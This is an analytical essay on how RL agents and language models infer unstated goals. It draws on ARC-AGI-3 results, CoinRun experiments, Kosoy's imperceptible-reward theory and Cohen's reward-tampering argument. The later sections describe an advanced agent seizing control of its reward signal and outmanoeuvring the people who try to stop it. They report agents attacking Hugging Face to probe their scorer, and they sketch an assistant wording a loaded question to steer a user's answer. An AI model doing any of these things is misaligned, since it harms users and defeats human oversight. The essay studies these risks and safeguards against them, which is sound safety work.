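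On present evidence, an agent does not need a built-in belief to earn a high return on tasks like those it trained on. There is stronger evidence for teaching agents to predict rewards than for building in a belief, though it comes from small tasks and from benchmarks with uneven baselines. Prediction also makes an agent's expectations easier to inspect, a benefit that return does not measure. In the grid task, VariBAD's decoder showed where the agent expected to find reward and whether it had ruled out the cells it had checked. RL² has no such decoder, so a designer would have to train a probe to find out whether its memory contains a belief.

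## Whether more capable models already work out unknown goals

Whether the weakness will last also depends on which explanation is right. Larger models trained the same way should share it if it comes from the training methods, but if it comes from too little variety in training, it may fade without anyone working on it, because the general-purpose language models of 2026 have trained on a far wider range of tasks than earlier agents. Results from the Adaptive Agent could not settle this because it always received a description of its goal. The best test so far is ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026.

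### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small puzzle games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the objects are or how to win. Language models are told in the prompt only that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win. The reward for completing a level is moving on to the next. Later levels combine elements introduced in earlier ones, so a player can carry a hypothesis about the goal forward and can discover in a later level that it was wrong.

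Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them solved completely at first sight. These tests also supplied a human baseline h for each level, roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An agent that completes the level in a actions scores

(h / a)²

with the ratio capped at 1.15. Twice the human number of actions earns 25 per cent, and ten times earns 1 per cent. In practice, official runs stop at five times the human number, where a level is worth 4 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an agent that completes only the first, at human speed, earns 6.7 per cent for the game.

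Scoring counts actions taken to experiment the same as any others, but it does not count thinking. To score well, the agent must therefore find out what it needs to know in few actions.

### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.50 per cent, according to the April version of the paper. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* then examined 160 runs by two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (which scored 0.43 per cent) and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 (0.18 per cent). ARC Prize wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' written reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

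Most often, a model learned what an action did but not how it helped reach the goal. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had found by the sixth step that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the container and dip it to reproduce the picture in the corner. In cn04, it found the right move, rotating a shape and then placing it, but wrongly took the goal to be making whole shapes overlap. It later mistook changes in the top row for progress. It scored zero on both games.

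The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which is about key combinations, as Breakout, the arcade game with a paddle and a wall of bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model's reasoning, which was only that the game "could be more like 'Breakout'". It was fine to consider Breakout as a hypothesis, but the model went wrong by spending its actions on things that matter in Breakout and not in ls20.

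In some runs, winning a level reinforced a wrong theory of the game. Opus 4.7 beat the first level of ka59 in 37 actions, acting on the theory that a click teleports the active character. The game is about matching and pushing shapes, but the first level could be won with the wrong theory. On the second level the theory became "click each target to fill it", and the run never recovered. The first win was consistent with both the wrong theory and the right one, so it gave no reason to prefer the wrong one.

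Opus 4.7 tended to settle early on one theory and stick to it, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but tended not to commit to it. In ar25, GPT-5.5 recognized that movements were mirrored, then moved between theories based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. In the terms used earlier, Opus 4.7 dropped its rival hypotheses too soon, and GPT-5.5 kept them but failed to adjust how much weight it gave each one. GPT-5.5 does not return its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize had to study it in a separate mode that asked for explanations, which calls for some caution in comparing the two.

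### Scores rose within months

On ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on its Provider Adapter harness. The second score leaves little room for improvement on that harness. Newer models have come out since, but the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* used other benchmarks to compare Claude Fable 5.2 with Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon in November.

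A harness is the program that connects a model to the game. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that the harness controls what the model sees and remembers, which tools it has, how it organizes its planning, and how often it is called. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

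That difference matters a great deal for an agent that has to track a belief. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol on the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part of it. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

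OpenAI stands to gain from this result, but the explanation is plausible, and the foundation has since accepted such settings. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, told The Decoder that general API settings are fair if nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them.

This also means that some of what looked like poor reasoning about uncertainty in the earlier failures may have been forgetting. An agent that has to work out the game again at every move will keep reopening questions, as GPT-5.5 did in ar25. The feed-forward agents in CoinRun had a similar problem, because they had no memory in which to keep a belief.

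Memory does not account for the whole rise, though. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which discards private reasoning, about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Memory made a bigger difference when Astra was set to think for less time. Lowering the setting from maximum to medium cut its score on the Standard harness from 62.7 to 38.6 per cent, but barely changed its score on the Provider Adapter harness (98.6 and 98.4 per cent). Presumably Astra needs long thought on the Standard harness because it has to reconstruct so much at every move.

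Smaller systems are still far behind. ARC Prize's competition gives each entry one GPU and nine hours, with no internet connection. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) reports a system that scored 16.53 on hidden games under these limits.

### Theories written as programs

Other harnesses do more than preserve memory. In the most successful kind, the model writes its theory of the game as a program that predicts what each action will do. The harness can run the program against the recorded moves, and a wrong prediction exposes a fault in the theory. The model can also test plans in the program without using up actions in the real game.

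*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) says that Schema, a harness of this kind, constructs executable models. Its developers claim a score of 99 per cent with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, in an announcement quoted on Hacker News by the user westurner. The score covers only the public games. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) presents a simpler harness, NOOA, in which every batch of actions comes with a written prediction, so each batch also tests that prediction.

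GPT-5.6 Sol has played the 25 public games in all of these settings, so comparing its results shows more directly than usual how much the harness contributes.

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on public games, per cent |
|---|---|
| Standard | 13.3 |
| Reasoning kept and history condensed | 38.3 |
| NOOA | 85.1 |
| Schema | 95.35 |

Only the first of these figures comes from ARC Prize. Even GPT-5.5, one of the two models whose failures the foundation had analysed, reached 50.2 per cent with NOOA. The model could evidently form good theories of many of these games when an external system prompted it for predictions and kept the results.

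ARC Prize has good reasons to distrust harness scores on public games. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, and developers can study them. The foundation released a harness that gets 100 per cent on them by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and stayed at 0 on another. The developer of a prize-winning competition entry told ARC Prize that results on public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden set. Schema's 99 per cent is therefore much weaker evidence than Astra's 99.9 per cent.

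### Do the models test rival goals?

Liu and colleagues offer the most direct evidence. They recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games, and compared 144 successful runs from these recordings with 119 successful runs by language models. The models used Schema and two other harnesses, for which their reasoning was public. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the labelling, and the researchers checked samples of it.

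The goal of the level was still undecided on 83 occasions in the models' runs, and on 79 of these the model had recorded at least one candidate goal. People had candidates on 36 of 57 such occasions. In ar25, for example, a Claude model using Schema wrote that the goal was unknown, considered aligning a shape with a target or fitting it into a template, and then identified the winning condition from the results of its moves. In an earlier run of the same game, Opus 4.7 had ended up with invented rules about punching holes. The newer run used a different model and a different harness, so the comparison can't show which made the difference.

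The models also gathered information on purpose. About 42 per cent of their actions were meant at least partly to learn something, compared with about 38 per cent of people's actions. In both groups, roughly half of these actions tested a specific hypothesis. People were much more likely to try something just to see what would happen (41 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the models).

Miessler's *I Played ARC-AGI-3 With My Own Method* describes how one of his agents planned a winning sequence in which move 21 would also show which of two theories about a pursuing enemy was right. This is a personal blog about his own system, so it shows only that a single move can both advance a plan to win and resolve uncertainty.

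However, even the successful models accepted 593 false conclusions about how the games worked. They corrected 451, leaving 142 with no recorded correction, more than one per winning run. Some of these errors may not have mattered for the level at hand, but they confirm, as ka59 showed, that an agent can win with a false theory. People accepted only 15 false conclusions, but Liu and colleagues caution that the two numbers are not really comparable because models write down far more explicit claims than people say aloud.

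### What efficiency leaves out

ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. An agent can't do that by acting at random, because the foundation rejected any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts when it designed the games. Astra must have either learned a lot from few moves or guessed well, and the score does not distinguish the two. If a game resembles something the model already knows, its most efficient strategy is to assume the obvious goal and pursue it. Liu and colleagues found that the models recognized between 7 and 11 per cent of a game's mechanisms before seeing them in action, compared with 4 per cent for people.

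Squaring the efficiency also favours guessing. Suppose a level has two equally likely goals, each 20 actions away, and the human baseline is 20 actions. An agent that guesses needs 20 actions if it is right and 40 if it has to go on to the other goal. An agent that first uses 8 actions to find out which goal is right always needs 28.

| Strategy | Average actions | Average score, per cent |
|---|---|---|
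| Guess | 30 | 62.5 |
| Test first | 28 | 51.0 |

The careful agent uses fewer actions on average but scores lower. As OpenAI points out, the models don't know the scoring rule either, so a model that takes extra moves to be sure of winning is acting reasonably given its instructions. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) also treats efficiency as insufficient evidence that a system adapts its reasoning to the task.

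A high score also doesn't show that a model's beliefs are calibrated. According to ARC Prize, Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, with its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning. Each set of rules is a single hypothesis, which Astra may have weighed against others or reached by revising one theory at a time until its predictions were correct. Revising one theory at a time works well in a game where a mistake wastes a few moves, but badly where the first mistake has serious consequences.

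With Schema or NOOA, the belief may also be partly outside the model. If an outside program stores the history and exposes failed predictions, it does part of what Bayes' rule would require. This may not matter to somebody who wants a working system, but it matters for the dispute, because the same model without the program might go back to clicking on targets. Astra's scores are less open to this objection, since the Provider Adapter harness only preserves and condenses what the model itself has produced.

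The results are strong evidence that current training methods can produce an agent that works out an unstated goal, but weaker evidence about why. If developers trained their models on many similar games, the rise would mainly support the third explanation, that agents learn to find out what is rewarded when it varies in training. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. All of these models also learned from huge amounts of text before any RL, so their success is little evidence about what a network trained by RL alone can do.

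To settle whether the models have a usable belief about the goal, researchers would need to measure that belief. They could pause a hidden game at several points, copy the model's memory, and ask the copy how likely each of several winning conditions is, so that the question doesn't affect the play. Over many games, conditions that the model rates at 70 per cent should turn out right about 70 per cent of the time. Because models can hold information without acting on it, researchers would also need to observe their behaviour. They could design games in which two goals fit all the early levels but require different actions later, then check whether the model tests more often when the penalty for testing is smaller and more levels remain.

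The same model should take this test with and without an outside program. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) built a series of agents that could be used to explain differences in score. The simplest keeps its theory as text, and the most elaborate must write a program that reproduces every recorded observation exactly. If only the agents with programs gave well-calibrated probabilities, much of that calibration would be due to the harness.

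## What happens when no further reward settles the question

A player in ARC-AGI-3 learns that it has reached the goal when the next level appears. Many deployed agents, such as a household robot trained in a simulator, may get no further reward, in which case they cannot test their reward hypotheses by trial and error. Researchers disagree about how an agent with several hypotheses should work out which is correct, and about whether people should want it to try.

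### One question to a person

Armstrong and colleagues designed their CoinRun agent to be deployed without reward. It first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and learned which situations gave reward. It then moved through 50 levels with the coin in random places, heading mainly right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each. The Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) compared these images with those from training and produced two reward functions. One gave a high value to reaching the end of the level, and the other to reaching the coin.

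The agent received no reward in the new levels, so they contained no evidence about which function was right. They did show that the two functions could make different predictions. Unlike an ordinary ensemble, ACE uses the new images to look for hypotheses that make the same predictions about past rewards but different predictions about the new levels.

The researchers tried two ways of acting on the result. In one, a "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two reward functions. This is Bayes-optimal if both hypotheses are equally likely and the agent can learn nothing more, because the expected return of any policy then depends only on the average reward. The prudent agent got the coin in 65.42 per cent of 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.13 per cent for a standard agent.

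The other agent showed a person two images, one typical of each hypothesis, and the person picked the one with the right goal. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward function, and got the coin in 71.70 per cent of test levels. In one level it jumped straight to a coin near some monsters, while the standard agent stayed back.

The person's answer therefore gained the agent about six percentage points over hedging, at least when the person wanted the coin. But ACE is a proprietary algorithm, two of its developers work for the company that owns it, and the test covers a single game in which one of two hypotheses was correct. If neither had been, the person would have had to choose between two wrong pictures. The researchers also built the question in, so the agent didn't decide whether it was worth asking. ACE supplies rival hypotheses,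 which the agents in earlier CoinRun experiments lacked, but the test doesn't show that an agent can judge when to find out which one is correct.

### Rewards that an agent has to measure

The person in the CoinRun experiment answered once, with almost no effort. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) studies agents that never see their reward but can estimate it through an experiment, which may take a lot of effort. People are often in this position. For example, somebody in Dominica who gives money to a malaria charity to save a life in Africa will probably never see the result.

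Some problems of this kind are impossible to learn. In Kosoy's simplest example, an agent has two actions. Under one hypothesis, the first action leads to a reward of 1 and the second to 0. Under the other, the rewards are reversed. The agent sees the same thing whatever it does. If the hypotheses are equally likely, every policy earns 0.5 per step on average, while an agent that knew the truth would earn 1. More experience never narrows this gap, even though no action does permanent damage.

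Replacing the hidden reward with the agent's own expectation of it doesn't avoid the problem. The expected return of every policy stays the same. In the example, the expected reward is 0.5 at every step whatever the agent does, so by that measure the agent appears to lose nothing, even though the loss is no smaller.

Kosoy argues that the problem with the example is that it gives different rewards to states that no observation can tell apart. Kosoy therefore defines a state by what the agent would observe in response to everything it might do, and attaches rewards only to states defined in this way. The reward must also vary smoothly between states, and a random mixture of two states must have the average of their rewards. The reward functions that meet these conditions are exactly those that an agent can measure, meaning that for each function, some experiment eventually ends with a result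 that equals, on average, the reward of the state in which it began.

Measuring a reward may destroy it. Kosoy imagines an agent that pulls levers on the outside of a closed box to make paperclips inside it. If the agent opens a shutter, it can see what it has made, but the machinery inside then moves chaotically and ruins the work. The agent has to look sometimes to learn what the levers do, but it has to leave the shutter closed most of the time.

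In another of Kosoy's examples, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It sees every ball clearly but doesn't know which metal is heavier until it weighs some. For tasks like this one, where the agent sees the state but not what the state is worth, Kosoy proves that an agent can eventually do almost as well as one that knew the task from the start. The proof requires, among other things, that the experiments have a limited average length. If n is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent, its average loss per step shrinks at least as fast as

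∛(ln n / n)

apart from a constant factor. When the agent sees its rewards, the corresponding expression has a square root. For a million steps, the cube root gives 0.024 and the square root 0.0037.

A rough calculation shows how a cube root can arise. An agent that sees its rewards can learn while it earns them, but this agent has to set steps aside for experiments. If it spends m of its n steps on them, the experiments lower its average reward per step by about m/n, and its remaining errors lower it by about 1/√m. The total loss per step is smallest when m grows in proportion to n^(2/3), and it then shrinks in proportion to 1/∛n.

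### When the signal is one of the hypotheses

In Kosoy's model, the designer specifies what counts as reward, so it is clear what an experiment should measure. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that has to infer what counts as reward from the rewards it receives. They argue that the agent can never separate a message about its goal from what the message refers to.

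Michael Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. Two hypotheses fit every reward so far. The first is that reward depends on the number on the box, and therefore on the state of the world. The second is that reward depends on the number the camera sees.

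Cohen's conclusion rests on six assumptions about a very advanced agent.

1. It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes taking account of the value of information.
3. It does not start out overwhelmingly convinced that reward depends on the world.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. Its possible actions include some that would give it lasting control over the signal.
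6. It can outmanoeuvre people who try to stop it.

A simple test would be to put a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The world hypothesis predicts that the reward will still match the number on the box, and the signal hypothesis predicts that it will match the number on the paper. The reward will match the paper because it comes through the camera, so Bayes' rule eliminates the world hypothesis. An agent that wants high reward for a long time now has a reason to take control of the signal and stop anyone from interfering with it. Cohen expects such an agent to use every resource it can get to protect the signal, including energy that people need to grow food.

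The agent reasoned correctly and chose a good experiment, and the box was accurate, but the remaining hypothesis is the one the designer didn't want.

Designers can't easily correct this with more feedback. Suppose they cover the camera themselves during training and press a button to tell the agent that those rewards don't count. The signal hypothesis then becomes "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which fits the data as well as before. Cohen thinks that adding exceptions like this might make the signal hypothesis so complicated that the agent never gives it significant weight, and would like researchers to investigate this.

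How much the agent gains from a test depends heavily on how far ahead it plans. Suppose ordinary good behaviour earns 0.8 per step under both hypotheses. Testing takes one step, which earns 1 if the signal hypothesis is true and 0 if the world hypothesis is true. An agent that learns that the signal is what counts can earn 1 at every later step. With n steps left, testing increases expected return if the probability of the signal hypothesis is above

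4 / (n + 4)

With ten steps left, the agent would test the hypothesis only if it considered it at least about 29 per cent likely. With a million steps left, that threshold falls to about 4 in a million, so the agent would test a hypothesis that it considered very unlikely. This is why Cohen considers a short planning horizon a possible safeguard. The calculation ignores the chance that people will notice and switch the agent off. Cohen thinks this risk would deter an agent that couldn't prevent it, so he doubts that the argument applies to only moderately capable agents.

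The third assumption can also fail. For a chess program, "winning gives reward" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games and that somebody could interfere with. The program would have no reason to test the second hypothesis and could hardly do so by moving chess pieces. Cohen expects the assumption to be more plausible for agents whose work already requires them to understand cameras, computers and people.

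### The abilities that the argument requires

The first two assumptions describe abilities that most of the agents in earlier experiments lacked. An agent that runs past the coin has no rival hypotheses about the game, let alone about its reward signal. Language models that answer before narrowing down the possibilities they listed themselves don't properly weigh the value of information. These weaknesses make agents less useful, but they also keep them from behaving as Cohen's argument describes.

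Cohen sees goal misgeneralization as a failure to generate and test hypotheses. If a star was always on the right in training and is now on the left, a rational agent would either go to the star or go right, depending on which goal it thought more likely, and try the other if no reward came. He expects agents that cannot do this to be less capable, so developers have a reason to fix the problem. An agent that tests its hypotheses properly would avoid the CoinRun failure, but might then discover that it can control its own reward.

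The recent ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that the first assumption is becoming more realistic, since the best models can now work out unstated goals. They provide little support for the third because, as in chess, a rule of the game such as "the level ends when the shapes match" is much simpler than any hypothesis about the computer that runs the game.

There is also evidence from outside games. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, investigated OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed mainly motivated to understand how their scorer worked. This fits the idea that capable agents investigate how people judge their work, but it doesn't show that they value reward for its own sake, because an agent that only wants to pass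 a test also has reason to learn how the test is marked.

### Whether trained agents aim at reward

The main objection is that RL need not produce agents that want reward. In the interview, the host cites Alex Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target*. On this view, the training algorithm uses reward to decide which policies to strengthen. The host compares this to picking the best dog in a litter and breeding from it. Its descendants may become very good at the task without knowing about the selection, let alone wanting to be selected.

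Cohen replies that the word "reward" causes confusion and that one can make the argument without it. To do well, an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing. That observation reaches the agent through a physical process that the agent could interfere with. He also finds it implausible that an agent could become much better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it.

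Cohen regards saying that a chess program "just wants to win" as another way of describing an agent that is certain that winning is what gives reward. The dispute is then about the third assumption and how strongly training favours hypotheses about the world.

The host also raises human evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who mostly care about other things. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and selects only on what actually happens, while an RL algorithm with a model of the world can also train a policy on imagined situations. For example, evolution has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, but a training algorithm could simulate a world that contained them.

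The experiments give some support to both sides. The CoinRun agents pursued the end of the level, as one would expect if the objection were right, and Shah and colleagues' agent followed a bad partner even though it could observe the penalties. Cohen's reply fits meta-RL agents such as RL² better, because they learn to treat the reward input as evidence about their current task.

Even then, it is hard to predict which hypothesis such an agent would adopt. If the signal and the world always agreed in training, the data fit both hypotheses equally well, as they did in CoinRun. The outcome would depend on the network's biases, which nobody has measured for hypotheses about reward signals. The argument is strongest as the conditional claim that, if an agent meets the assumptions, testing where its reward comes from is dangerous.

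### Pessimism

Cohen asks in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* whether researchers can design agents that avoid the assumptions. One design came before the argument itself. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule but plans for the worst. It ranks its models of the world by probability and takes the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. It then follows the policy

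π = argmax over π of min over ν of V(π, ν)

where ν ranges over the models it has kept and V(π, ν) is the expected return of policy π if model ν is true. In words, it judges each policy by the worst result that any plausible model predicts, and chooses the policy whose worst result is best.

In the safe/risky example, suppose the agent is 97 per cent sure that the risky action gives a reward of 1 every time. With β at 0.95, it considers only that model and takes the risky action. With β at 0.99, it also considers the model in which the risky action gives nothing. Trying the risky action once then has a worst case of 4.5 over ten steps, compared with 5.0 for playing safe, so the agent plays safe throughout, even though trying the risky action once would earn about 9.8 on average.

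The same caution would stop the agent from testing its reward signal. In the earlier calculation, ordinary good behaviour yields 0.8 per step under both hypotheses, while the test yields nothing if the world hypothesis is true. As long as that hypothesis is among the models the agent keeps, the worst case is better without the test, even with a million steps left. Pessimism therefore removes the second assumption, since the agent no longer gives up reward for information when the information's expected value is high. But if the world hypothesis falls outside the fraction β, pessimism no longer prevents the test.

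### Asking for help

An agent this cautious would learn very little alone, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates the reward the mentor would get in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. If the mentor then takes the risky action and gets a reward of 1, the agent can rule out the bad model and take that action itself from then on.

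Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run this agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of the agent asking for help approaches zero. They also prove that for any event in a broad class chosen in advance, a high enough β makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause it. So if nobody has ever caused a certain kind of disaster, the agent will probably not cause one, even if its designers never thought to describe it. The mentor could still cause it, and the agent might then do so too.

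The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the models the agent considers, and that real rewards never fall below some small positive amount. In general nobody can compute the agent's policy, so practical versions must approximate it. Cohen points to RAMBO, an offline RL method that trains two neural networks against each other. One models the world and is trained to lower the policy's return as far as possible while still fitting the recorded data. The other is the policy, which is trained to raise that return. He thinks a larger version might plausibly be both safe and better than people at its tasks, but experiments on recorded data cannot establish that.

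Asking also has a weakness, because an agent may be able to influence the answer. Suppose an assistant thinks a user is equally likely to want a summary or a full analysis. It expects a reward of 0.9 for delivering a summary if the user wants one, 0.6 for delivering an analysis if the user wants that, and nothing for delivering the wrong one. If it asks a neutral question first, it expects 0.75. But suppose it can word the question so that the user always answers "summary". It then expects 0.9 from the loaded question if it treats the answer as deciding what earns reward, so it has a reason to ask it. If it instead treats the answer as evidence about what the user already wanted, it learns nothing from the loaded question and expects only 0.45 from delivering a summary.

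The second assistant has a reason to ask honestly, but only if it is sure that reward depends on what the user wants. On Hear This Idea, Cohen also sees a similar ambiguity for agents that infer a goal from watching people. Such an agent might conclude that people act as they do to help each other, or to have human-like actions recorded on its machine. He considers the second hypothesis somewhat easier to dismiss than its counterpart in RL. He would prefer that developers train agents to imitate people rather than to maximize reward.
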